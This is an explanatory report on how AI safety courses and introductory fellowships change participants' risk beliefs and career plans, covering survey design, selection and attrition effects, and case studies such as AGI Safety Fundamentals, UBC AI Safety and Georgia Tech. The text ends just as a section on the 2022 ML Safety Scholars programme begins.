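# What AI safety courses and introductory fellowships change in students' risk beliefs and career plans

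## What the programmes are and how their effects are measured

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or systems pursuing goals nobody wanted. A central worry is loss of control, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report defines as scenarios in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition. The likelihood of such scenarios is disputed.

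The AI safety field is small. Dewi Erwan, chief executive of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online, said in October 2026 that about two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. People who take the risk seriously tend to conclude that the field needs more workers and that few students will find it on their own, so they run courses. Organisers report that their students leave more worried about AI, plan careers in safety and often take them up. It is hard to tell how much the courses cause these changes, because they also attract people who were already heading into the field.

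### Kinds of programme

An introductory fellowship is a part-time reading group, usually free, run by a student group or a non-profit. Participants meet weekly in small groups for about six to ten weeks to discuss AI safety texts from a syllabus. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is typical. It runs for eight weeks in small sections, each with an experienced teaching assistant, and participants have no work to do between meetings. Students who lose interest can stop attending.

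Students are less likely to drop out of a university course they take for credit, and they may have enrolled for reasons that have little to do with worry about AI. Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025) at Harvard was a graduate course on alignment and safety that required proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory. *Computer Science 690S* (2026), which Scott Niekum teaches at UMass Amherst, concentrates on machine-learning methods for learning from human demonstrations and preferences, so a student could take it just to learn machine learning.

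Bootcamps are short, intensive courses that teach the practical engineering skills safety research requires. The student groups at Harvard and MIT announced one for January 2023 in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, for interested students with little machine learning experience. Research fellowships usually come later. They are selective and often paid, and participants do supervised research. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes, gives cohort sizes of 30 for the bootcamp ARENA and 60 for MATS, one of the best-known research fellowships. SPAR, a remote programme run by the non-profit Kairos, is less intensive. Its participants work on three-month projects under a mentor for 5 to 20 hours a week.

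Many people go through two or three of these programmes in turn. If a student reads the syllabus at university, learns to code models at a bootcamp and then joins a research fellowship, all three programmes may count that student as a success. Adding up the programmes' totals would therefore count some careers several times.

### The Cambridge curriculum

Most introductory fellowships derive from one syllabus. In 2020 the AI safety community in Cambridge, England, had little more than a group that discussed papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas. That November Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, offered to put together a structured introduction, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work that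 people do.

Ngo and his colleagues tested it between January and March 2021 on ten organisers of AI safety groups from around the world, partly to train them to lead their own groups. Ngo led one group of five for seven weeks, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger led the other. Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and the programme opened online that summer to 168 participants. Their answers about their career plans became one of the field's first published measurements.

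Roughly the first half of the syllabus explained why advanced AI might be dangerous, and the second half covered proposals for making it safe, with a week on governance at the end. Participants who dropped out halfway had therefore seen the arguments for worrying but little of the safety research. The choice of texts could matter too. One early participant objected that the required readings on AI goals assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals, and Ngo replaced one of them with a text that argues the point.

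Student groups soon copied the syllabus. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups extended it to ten weekly two-hour meetings, with all the reading done during the meetings. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism student groups, directed organisers to the same curriculum on a resource page. By about the end of that year BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula.

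BlueDot grew out of the Cambridge programme in August 2022 and is now by far the field's largest course provider. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants, and it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total has now passed 10,000, including people who took courses in AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot has a staff of 20 and has raised $71 million. It now offers courses of 25 to 40 hours, which students finish in one intensive week or spread over several. Results from the two- or three-month course of 2022 may not hold for the one-week version.

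### Beliefs, plans and moves

A course might change what its students believe, what they plan or what they do. To measure belief, organisers ask students to rate how important the problem is or to give a risk estimate, which is their own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe (often written "p(doom)"). A plan is a student's stated intention to work on AI safety, or their stated likelihood of doing so. A move is actually starting such work, for example in a job or a funded research post, and each organiser has to decide what counts. Kairos, for instance, counts only full-time roles at organisations it considers mission-aligned in AI safety or policy. A looser count might include anyone who went on to a further course.

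Students' risk beliefs can easily change without their career plans changing, and vice versa. A medical student can raise their estimate of AI risk from 2% to 10% and stay in medicine. Another student may arrive fully convinced of the risk, learn in week six that there are paid jobs in the field, and change career plans without changing their beliefs.

Students can even plan to work on alignment before they are convinced of the risk. The Harvard and MIT organisers pitched alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and only secondarily as an important one, so a student could take it up mainly out of interest. In the discussion under their update, an organiser at the University of Southern California wrote that a good chunk of the group there was still not convinced that AGI poses an existential risk this century.

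Students who plan to work in AI safety may not find a job. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one reader describes organisations selective enough to hire the top 1% of applicants. Some people also need encouragement to change careers. Kairos found that short in-person workshops were the best way it knew of getting people who had already encountered AI safety to "finally make the pivot into full-time work". A rise in stated plans is therefore a poor guide to how many people will be in the field a year later. A graduate taking a safety job is also weak evidence that the course changed their plans, because they may have settled on the job long before the first session.

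### Instruments

The simplest design is the pre-post survey, in which organisers ask students the same question before and after the course. If the survey is matched, organisers can link each student's two answers and calculate how much that student's answer changed. If it is unmatched, they can only compare the two group averages, which may come from rather different sets of people. However, students may be less candid in a matched survey if they have to put their names on their answers.

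Even a matched survey can mislead if students understand the question differently the second time. For example, a student who has read two blog posts might rate their grasp of alignment at 6 out of 10, then give a 5 eight weeks later, having learned a good deal and seen how much more there is to know. Evaluators call this change in a person's frame of reference between two tests a response shift (UW-Madison Division of Extension, *Retrospective Post then Pre*, 2021). It can also affect questions about careers, because a beginner who says they are "fairly likely" to take a job in AI safety has little idea what the job involves.

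One remedy is the retrospective pretest, a single survey at the end of the course that asks students for their current view and the view they recall having before the course. It is also called the "thentest" because participants answer as they were "then" (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011). Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* counts the single sitting among the method's strengths, since people dislike filling in the same form twice.

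UW-Madison's guide goes further and says the design reduces or eliminates response-shift bias. That may be true, but the design introduces other problems. Memory is unreliable, and people who have just spent eight evenings on a course have some reason to remember knowing and caring less beforehand. Those who leave early never see the form, so the "before" figure describes only those who stayed to the end.

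Alumni follow-ups look for career changes months or years after a programme. Organisers either survey former participants, in which case the results depend on who replies, or look them up in public profiles. Kairos recently took the second approach, using an AI agent to search for past participants in full-time safety roles and checking each match by hand. It found around 80 people. This kind of search doesn't require participants' cooperation and records actual jobs rather than intentions, but it can't show what those people would be doing if Kairos had never existed.

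### The counterfactual

The effect of a course is the difference between what a student believed or did afterwards and what the same person would have believed or done without it. What would have happened without the course is called the counterfactual, and it can never be observed. If 30 of 100 alumni work in AI safety and 22 of them would have done so anyway, the course added 8 people to the field, but its published placement rate will be 30%.

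Thomas-Walters asks both whether the participant would have reached the job without the programme and whether the employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. If the answer to either is yes, the programme has changed who works where without enlarging the field. Participants can guess at the answer to the first question, but the second is a question for employers, which student surveys don't cover.

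The measured effect also depends on when the follow-up takes place. In a reply to Thomas-Walters's audit, MATS says its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. If a course leads someone to enter the field after nine months instead of eighteen, a follow-up at twelve months will correctly show an effect. A follow-up at twenty-four months will show none, because the person would have been in the field by then anyway, even though the course added nine months of work.

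### Four filters and the news

Published figures include only students who apply, are admitted by the organisers, finish the course and answer the survey. Each step can retain a larger share of keen students than of lukewarm ones. The table traces these steps for an invented course at an invented university where nobody changes their mind.

| Stage | People | Already planning a safety career | Share |
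|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Applied | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Admitted | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Finished | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Answered the final survey | 30 | 15 | 50% |

If organisers survey everyone at the first session but only those who reply at the end, the share planning a safety career could double from 25% to 50% even if the teaching changed nobody's plans. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who is in the group. The 2022 Harvard and MIT fellowship lost about half of its participants. It drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote it up.

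Matching each person's first and last answers fixes part of this problem. For the thirty people who gave both, it would show 50% before and 50% after, which is accurate for that group. It would not show how the course affected the seventy who left or did not respond, and they may have reacted quite differently.

Matching also cannot undo the first two filters. Thomas-Walters quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course at BlueDot, as saying that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". That interest is often still growing when someone applies. An applicant might have read further, met people in the field and changed plans over the same two months without the course, and a matched survey would count all of that change as an effect of the course. The survey can also understate the effect, because a student who starts out rating the problem 9 out of 10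 has almost no room to rise. One way around the selection problem is to compare applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it, a method known as regression discontinuity.

A fifth problem is that AI news changes people's views while a course is running. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos reports that many applicants to its programmes trace their interest to recent events, including the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

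Career plans shift with the news even among people who are not taking a course. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs in mathematics at almost 60 institutions. Of the 268 who answered, nearly 70% said they were becoming less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese press account of the survey. The respondents were volunteers, and those who felt unsettled may have been the most likely to reply. Thinking of leaving academic mathematics is also different from choosing a career in AI safety. Still, these people's plans were changing without a course. If some of them had been taking an introductory fellowship that term, a survey at the last session would have recorded the same change, and the organisers would have attributed it to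 the readings. To separate the effect of the course from that of the news, organisers would also need to survey similar people outside the course on the same dates.

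## A remembered change in career plans in the 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals programme

EA Cambridge surveyed the participants of AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 without a comparison group. It was a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It advertised the summer round on AI safety mailing lists and through other effective altruism groups, so many of the applicants had probably already encountered the subject. The organisers expected around 50 applications and received about five times as many (they report 258 in one place and 268 in another). They admitted 168 people, a little under two thirds of applicants.

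Each week participants did about two hours of reading, then met online for 90 minutes in groups of about five with a facilitator. After seven weeks of discussions, they could spend another four weeks on their own project. About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. By mid-November, 83 people had returned the final feedback form, a response rate of 49%.

The organisers' headline result was that participants became 10% more likely, on average, to pursue a career in AI safety. This is a rise in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On average, respondents put their likelihood at 68.0% at the end of the programme and recalled that it had been 57.5% beforehand, a difference of 10.5 points.

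Individual answers varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points for the remembered likelihood and 22.3 for the current one. The margin of error for the average change depends on how closely each person's two answers were correlated. If the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8, the margin would be about 3 to 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

The facilitators' answers provide a rough check on the 68%. Fifteen of the 28 facilitators returned a form, and on average they thought 1.5 people in each group were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety, or about 30% of a group of five. If participants' own answers followed a bell curve, about 30% of them would also be above 80%. This agreement is not surprising, because the facilitators had heard participants discuss their plans for seven weeks. It also doesn't check how likely participants were to go into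 AI safety before the programme, and the reported change depends just as much on that.

### The case for asking at the end

Participants gave both figures on the same form after the programme, so the 57.5% comes from memory. The organisers chose this design, known as a retrospective pretest, because they thought applicants might overstate their interest in an AI safety career to get a place. Suppose an applicant privately puts the chance of pursuing such a career at 40%, writes 70% on the application and finishes the course at 60%. Comparing the final answer with the application would show a fall of 10 points, although the applicant's private estimate had risen by 20 points.

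Evaluators have long worried about this. Nimon and colleagues list deliberate distortion "to access desired training" among the recognised faults of an ordinary pretest. Applicants to EA Cambridge's programme had some reason to sound keen, because it turned away more than a third of them. BlueDot Impact explains that the follow-up of the 2022 round nevertheless took its baseline from application forms. Organisers can remove most of the incentive to distort answers, without relying on memory, by surveying people after they are accepted but before the first session. However, this requires a second survey and does not solve the problem of response shift.

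There is good evidence that response shift can make an ordinary pretest inaccurate. Nimon and colleagues studied 139 managers on a leadership course, all of whom had taken a test of leadership judgement about a week earlier. Some managers rated their own skills on arrival, and those ratings were almost uncorrelated with their test scores. After the course, managers rated how good they had been before it. When they did this on a separate form, their ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 with the test scores, close to what earlier research had found for ratings by subordinates. Managers apparently judged their earlier skills more accurately after the course than before it.

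*An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* also found that change measured from a remembered baseline agreed better with an objective measure than change measured from an ordinary pretest did. People who give a lower rating in retrospect may still remember their first one. Kelly (2019), in *Children's Opinion of Retrospective Pre-Post 'Then-Test' Survey Validity*, describes a 1979 experiment in which participants could still recall their original answers accurately but thought the revised ones were closer to the truth.

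It is less clear how much of this applies to career plans. The managers misjudged their skills because they didn't yet know what good leadership involved. People need less expertise to say how likely they are to take up a career, although a beginner may have only a vague idea of the work. A percentage is also more definite than a 5 on a seven-point scale, and *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that explicitly worded scales reduced response shift. For the 2021 survey, the applicants' incentive to exaggerate is therefore a stronger reason than response shift for asking at the end.

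### The case against it

People tend to assume that a course changes those who take it, which psychologists call an implicit theory of change. When they try to remember what they were like before, they may start from how they are now and subtract what they think the course added. Kelly describes a study by Ross and Conway of a programme that did not work by any objective measure. Its participants still reported having learned something, and they remembered their earlier knowledge as lower than they had rated it at the time.

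Participants may also want to please the people who taught them. Hill and Betz (2005), in *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest*, examined the answers of 100 parents who had attended a family programme, and found that the gap between original and remembered ratings was larger on questions about socially desirable parenting. The AI safety seminar was set up to bring people into the field, so participants would have had little doubt about which answer on careers the organisers hoped for.

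Nimon and colleagues tried to measure how much people exaggerate. They did this by also asking the managers how stimulating they found their work, which the leadership course didn't teach. The table shows the improvement, in standard deviations, reported by managers who, like EA Cambridge's participants, took no pretest.

| Layout of the "now" and "before" questions | Skills the course taught | Interest in work, which it did not teach |
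|---|---|---|
| Side by side on one form | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| On two separate forms | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The managers reported improvement on both, and reported more when they could see the two answers side by side. On the same measure, the rise in the 2021 programme is 0.44 (10.5 points divided by a typical spread of 24), only slightly more than the 0.41 that managers reported, on a single form, for something their course had not covered. Some of the managers' improvement may have been real, since a good course can send people back to work in a better mood, and managers who had also rated their work on the first day showed part of the improvement. But any exaggeration in the managers' answers could equally have inflated the 2021 figure.

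The best contrary evidence comes from a German medical school. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, asked 83 students to rate their knowledge on 33 points at the start and end of a six-week module on the heart and lungs. At the end, the students also rated what they remembered knowing at the start. The average gain was 58.9% using the original starting ratings and 62.2% using the remembered ones. The following year, the researchers compared the two layouts. Students who gave both ratings side by side reported a gain of 67.4%, against 66.0% for those who used separate lists.

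These students rated themselves on concrete statements, such as whether they knew the five main risk factors for coronary artery disease, which probably made a flattering memory less likely than a general question about leadership would. They lowered their starting ratings most for high blood pressure and influenza. Both are familiar illnesses that a student might wrongly think they understood, so the remembered ratings may well have been more accurate than the original ones.

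The bias also looked small because the students had learned so much. Their remembered ratings averaged 0.18 standard deviations below their original ones. A shift of that size in the 2021 programme would lower the remembered likelihood of an AI safety career by 4 to 5 points, nearly half of the reported rise. If respondents did remember their earlier likelihood as that much lower than it was, the true rise among them was about 6 points.

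Other courses have produced larger shifts. Bartos, Posadas and colleagues (2023), in *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention*, surveyed 31 music students halfway through a course and again at the end. The effect size was 0.28 measured against the students' halfway answers and 0.60 measured against their later memory of that point. They interpret the difference as response shift, but they had no objective measure of mindfulness, and the numbers would have been the same if students had wrongly remembered being less mindful at the halfway point.

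Nimon and colleagues recommend also giving people an ordinary pretest, then asking for their current and remembered ratings on separate forms. If EA Cambridge had done this, it would at least know how much participants' remembered ratings differed from those they gave at the start.

### The 85 people who did not answer

The 10.5 points describe the 83 people who returned the form. The average change for all 168 also depends on the other 85:

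average change = (83 × 10.5 + 85 × *x*) / 168

Here *x* is the average change among the 85 people who did not answer. If their plans changed as much as everyone else's, the overall figure stays at 10.5. If their plans did not change, it falls to 5.2. To cancel the rise, they would need to have become, on average, about 10 points less likely to enter the field.

Zero is a cautious guess for *x*, but the true value could be lower, because some participants turned away from the field. One respondent, who had been considering AI safety for five years, became much more certain that it was the wrong career. Others who reached that conclusion early may have left before filling in the form, though the course may still have helped them. However, at least 37 of the people who attended most of the discussions never returned the form, and there is no obvious reason to think the course had no effect on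 any of them. Others may have dropped out for practical reasons. The scheduling software failed for participants in India, and some groups struggled to find a time that suited several time zones.

If we allow only for non-response, the average change was probably between 5 and 10 points. If respondents also remembered their starting point as 4 or 5 points too low, the low estimate drops from 5 to about 3. Even that would include any change that would have happened without the course.

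On the same form, participants reported whether their view of the risk from future AI systems had changed. Of those who answered, 42% were more concerned, 49% reported no change, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. Some of those who were more concerned had learned of new ways things could go wrong, or had been surprised by how few people were working on the problem. Those who were less concerned mentioned how much researchers disagree with one another.

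This question also relies on memory, because it asks people to judge their own change directly. Still, if respondents had mainly wanted to please the organisers, fewer would presumably have said that seven weeks of reading about AI risk had not changed their level of concern. The 42% who reported more concern were about 35 people, or 21% of everyone admitted if none of the non-respondents became more concerned. The question also didn't measure how much concern increased, so someone whose risk estimate rose from 5% to 6% would count the same as someone who lost sleep over the risk.

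### A better use of time

The organisers also reported that participants "overwhelmingly" considered the programme 2 to 10 times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time, but cautioned that not everyone had filled in the form. If the 85 people who did not answer found the programme as valuable as the alternative, an average multiple of 2 among respondents falls to 1.5 for the whole intake, and an average of 10 falls to 5.4. The multiple was presumably below 1 for people who quit because they had something better to do.

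A bigger problem with this claim than non-response is that the question asks people to estimate their own counterfactual. Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, tested whether people can do this. They surveyed 81 graduate students in education who were on average about two and a half years into their degrees. All of them rated their current research skills on a seven-point scale. A random half then rated the skills they had when they joined the university, and the others rated the skills they would have now if they had never joined. The average rating was 3.17 in the first group and 3.10 in the second.

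People normally pick up some research skills in two and a half years, but these students thought that if they had spent that time elsewhere, they would have been no more skilled than when they started. Lam and Valencia suggest that people cannot imagine the hypothetical, so they report what they remember of the past instead. With only 81 students, they could not rule out a modest difference between the hypothetical and remembered answers. If participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals made the same mistake, they compared the course with a summer in which they learned nothing about AI safety. That would make the course look more effective than it was, because many participants had applied through AI safety mailing lists and would probably have learned something without it.

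In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared trainees' opinions of a much larger programme, a US government job-training scheme, with its effects as estimated from a randomised experiment, and found no relationship between the two. Trainees tended to rate the scheme more highly when they had received more services, were doing better afterwards or had seen their situation improve more since the start. EA Cambridge's participants put in nearly five hours a week and gave the programme 8.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. The job-training evidence suggests that such participants would rate it highly whether or not it had made much difference to them.

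Some participants described in more detail what they would have done without the programme, and these comments are more useful than the multiples. One said they would have had a bit more downtime over those few months and would probably have read most of the material anyway, but months or years later. Another said they would have spent a further year or two dipping into technical papers without knowing which ones mattered. A third had already intended to leave a job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and found that the weekly sessions made leaving easier to plan.

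## Career plans at the first and last session of a student group's course

UBC AI Safety, a student group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, asked students about their career plans at the first and last sessions of its course, rather than relying on their memory later. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they founded the group in 2024, in their last year as undergraduates, hoping to get one to three students excited about the subject. Their technical introductory course drew 58 applications in its first term. They accepted 32 people and put them in four groups, which met weekly for an hour of silent reading, an hour of discussion and a free dinner.

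After the first and seventh (final) sessions, participants anonymously rated their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The mean was 3.41 across 22 answers after the first session and 3.69 across 16 answers after the last. The median was 3.5 both times. The group ran the course again in the new year, but Josh forgot the survey, so the results cover only the first term.

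These students already had their places and did not give their names, so they had little reason to exaggerate. However, they first answered after a session, so the starting figure already includes any effect of that session.

The share of respondents who intended to have such a career was half at both the first session (11 of 22) and the last (8 of 16), although the mean answer rose. These counts follow from the medians. Every answer was a whole number, so a median of 3.5 means that half the students chose 4 or 5 and half chose 3 or less.

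### What 38 answers can show

Josh concluded that the course might have had a modest effect on career plans but probably not a big one. The survey alone is too small to support even that. The founders did not publish the spread of the answers, but a standard deviation of about 1.1 would be ordinary for a five-point scale. The uncertainty is then:

standard error = 1.1 × √(1/22 + 1/16) ≈ 0.36

95% interval = 0.28 ± 2.03 × 0.36 ≈ −0.45 to 1.0

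That range runs from a drop of nearly half a point in students' average inclination towards a safety career to a rise of a full point, which would be a large effect for seven evenings. In the 2021 programme, the rise based on participants' recollections was 0.44 standard deviations, or about half a point on this scale. The UBC result is compatible with a rise of that size and with no change.

Assuming a smaller spread in the answers would not make the result conclusive. The published means and medians limit how small the spread could be, and even the smallest spread consistent with them gives an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, which includes zero. The group would have needed about 240 answers at each session to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.28, but it admitted 32 people.

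### The students who left

Even the small rise in the mean may not reflect anyone changing their mind. Suppose the 16 people who answered at the end were all among the 22 who answered at the start. The first 22 answers add up to 75 and the last 16 to 59. If none of the 16 changed their answer, the answers of the six who left must add up to 16, an average of about 2.7. The table shows how the change among those who stayed depends on what the six who left had answered.

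| Leavers' average at session 1 | Stayers' average at session 1 | Stayers' average at session 7 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.69 | 0.13 |
| 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.69 | 0.28 |
| 4.00 | 3.19 | 3.69 | 0.50 |

The rise seems more likely to reflect a combination of attrition and real change than attrition alone. The six leavers could plausibly have averaged 2.7, since a student with no interest in a safety career has less reason to return. But half the students agreed with the sentence at each session. For attrition to explain the whole rise, three of the leavers would have to have agreed with it and at least two of the other three strongly disagreed, which would be an odd mixture. The leavers may also have been keener than average, perhaps because they found the material too basic, in which case the course had a larger effect than the means suggest.

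The founders could have settled this with a matched survey, comparing the 16 stayers' final answers with their own earlier ones. Students could have stayed anonymous by writing the same made-up code word on both forms. Matching would also have made the estimate more precise, because much of the uncertainty comes from differences between students that existed before the course. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error for 16 pairs would be about 0.45 instead of 0.73.

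Matching each student's first and last answers would also show whether many students moved a little or a few moved a lot. Two students going from 3 to 5 would raise the mean of a group of 16 by 0.25, almost the entire rise at UBC. In such a small field, two new recruits would arguably matter more than a slight rise in interest among all 16.

### Why so few plans changed

Josh had expected students to change their career plans more than they did. He thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and he hoped that strong arguments would be enough to persuade students, who often give little thought to their choice of career. As a facilitator, he did not get the impression that people were changing their plans.

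Some of Josh's explanations concern jobs. Paid openings in AI safety are scarce and competitive, and students notice this early. UBC had no faculty interested in the subject, Vancouver had no significant AI safety organisations, and, unlike groups at Harvard and Berkeley, the group had no alumni with impressive safety jobs to point to. Some students were short of money or had families who expected something more secure. Josh also suspects that members were not convinced enough to spend months training without pay. He writes that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments about AI risk, and that few people make major changes to their lives because of an idea.

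The survey covered only what students intended to do, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A second question about how serious they thought the risk was would have helped.

The wording may also have missed some changes in career plans. The founders had advertised AI safety as including bias, misinformation and deepfakes, and most of the group's members cared mainly about present-day harms. A student who decided during the course to work on detecting deepfakes would have had no reason to agree more strongly with a sentence about global catastrophe.

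The students' behavior is consistent with a small effect. Nobody completed the optional project that the founders offered during the reading break, and two people came to the short hackathon they held afterward. Only one first-term participant wanted to facilitate in the second term. None of this is strong evidence of indifference, though, because the hackathon took place in the week before final exams and had no mentors.

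Josh nevertheless knows of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. Around 50 people took part in the group's programmes in its first year, so seven would be about 14% of them. Before term began, the founders aimed to have at least four people working on AI safety within two years because of the group. Seven is more than four, but Josh is only guessing that the group helped cause some of these moves.

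Half of those who answered the first survey already intended to have such a career, so all seven could have had that intention before the course. Lucy met one future member at a dance class, where she happened to mention forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later won places in MATS and Anthropic's research fellowship. If he is one of the seven, the group may have helped him pursue this career, but it did not introduce him to the field.

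### Retention in other groups

At least 16 of the 32 people admitted at UBC attended the last session. Lucy and Josh consider this retention strong for a student group and wonder whether the free dinners explain it. Other organisers have published similar or lower figures for technical courses. AIS Collab Germany, which runs online and local discussion groups for students and professionals, reported on two rounds in 2023 and 2024. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative compared group sizes at the start and end of its 2025–26 courses. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, the founder of a group at George Washington University describes a fellowship for writing policy memos.

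| Course | Stayed to the end | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, technical, autumn 2022 | about 60 of 130, before the course had ended | 46% |
| Harvard and MIT, governance, autumn 2022 | 14 of 15, before the course had ended | 93% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 30 of 63 | 48% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | rough estimate | 50% |
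| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | rough estimate | 85% |
| George Washington, policy writing, spring 2026 | 5 of 12 | 42% |

These shares depend on whether organisers count everyone who applied or only those who attended a session. The German group received 118 applications for its winter round, and 55 of those applicants never came to a session. Its completion rate was 48% among those who attended at least one session, but 25% among all applicants. BlueDot Impact, a larger provider, also lost participants, with 67% attending the eighth session of its course, according to *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024).

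People also leave for reasons other than losing interest in the subject. Attrition was much higher at MIT than at Harvard, and the organisers suggest that this was partly because the MIT programme started later, had no office to meet in and attracted fewer groups of friends. Many participants said their favourite part was the recent research on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. It came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left, some of whom might have enjoyed it.

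Organisers can reduce attrition by giving people a reason to finish. TARA, a part-time Australian programme described in *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and returned A$165 to those who completed the programme. All 19 people who completed it answered the final survey. A deposit probably also discourages less committed applicants from joining, so those who finish are more like those who start, but less like students in general.

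### Surveys only at the end

In the UBC survey, the founders asked students about their career plans both before and after the course. None of the reports from Harvard and MIT, Germany, Georgia Tech or George Washington includes a career question that students answered at both times.

The German organisers asked about career plans at the end of the course and report that about a quarter of participants planned to pursue careers related to AI safety. But only around 18 of 63 people answered in the winter and 8 of 60 in the summer, so a quarter is four or five people in the winter and two in the summer. If nobody else had such plans, the shares of all participants were about 7% and 3%. Without a starting figure, we also can't know whether these people already had the same plans when they arrived.

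The organisers also asked whether people would have engaged with AI safety without the course. About half of the winter respondents (roughly nine people) and a quarter of the summer respondents (roughly two) said they would not have. This is another question that asks participants to guess what they would have done otherwise. The organisers call the results indicative and recommend a follow-up survey after three months.

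The founder of the student group at George Washington University set targets in January, before the group's programme began, which makes it harder to report only what went well. One target was for at least four members to find roles in technology policy or at think tanks. In the exit survey, three members said they had found such roles, and three more were waiting to hear back. Kairos, which supports such groups, provided most of the group's funding.

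The founder is fairly confident that at least three members who would not otherwise have done so are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy, but warns that the people who stayed are a very biased sample. Most of the members' memos were about topics such as deepfakes, mental health chatbots and economic growth, and the founder thinks many members still do not grasp the larger risks. Some of the three may therefore have changed their career plans without becoming much more worried about catastrophe.

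### Georgia Tech's placements

Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members secured paid fellowships or full-time roles in what they call an outlier year. Their destinations included MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The count does not separate fellowships lasting a few months from permanent jobs.

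It is unclear how many people these 15 were drawn from. The group admitted about 169 people to its introductory courses in 2025–26, which would make the placement rate 9%. It also reports having 50 to 100 active members, which would make the rate 15% to 30%. But the 15 include everyone who found a role since the group's previous update, and some of them may have taken the course in an earlier year. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that the group taught 16 cohorts of six to eight students in 2024–25. Adding those roughly 110 students to the 169 lowers the rate to about 5%.

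Yixiong and Parv also estimate that over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken its introductory course, while under 20% of those who took the course became engaged members. The first figure does not show that the course made students more engaged, because it would be just as high if the course had no effect and students who were already keen signed up for it.

Besides teaching, the organisers hold about four one-to-one meetings with newcomers each week, refer promising members to openings, recommend them for research projects and send them to workshops. In 2025–26 they took some of them to Washington and to a conference in Berkeley. They advise other groups to concentrate on a few exceptional people, and one sign they look for is an impressive achievement in the person's own field. Such people would be more likely than others to win a competitive fellowship even without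 the group. Almost everyone in the group who has completed such a fellowship, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, expressed an interest in the subject early on.

The organisers' success stories are about personal contact. Parv went to dinner with Yixiong one Tuesday and became an organiser within about a week. He went on to the Astra research fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. Another member, Glenn, already had his own research when the two of them met him to hear about it. After further conversations, he joined MATS and is now starting an organisation.

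The student group had less success when it left people to work more independently. Around 40 people joined its self-directed coding groups, where mentors helped only on request, and two still work with the student group. Organisers also encouraged graduates of the introductory course to develop their own research ideas and offered to help them find mentors, but nobody pursued a project.

This contrast might mean that personal attention changes careers, or that organisers give it to people who would have succeeded anyway. The group could investigate this by finding out what happened to the 92 technical applicants it turned down in autumn 2025. The organisers say they missed several great applicants that term because they had no room, and some of those people may have entered the field without the course.

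## A survey of graduates only in the 2022 ML Safety Scholars programme

In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran ML Safety Scholars, an online course on machine learning (ML) and AI safety, mostly for undergraduates. The Center paid its students, so it had more leverage to get surveys back than student groups, which rely on goodwill. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, reports that over 450 people applied and the Center admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

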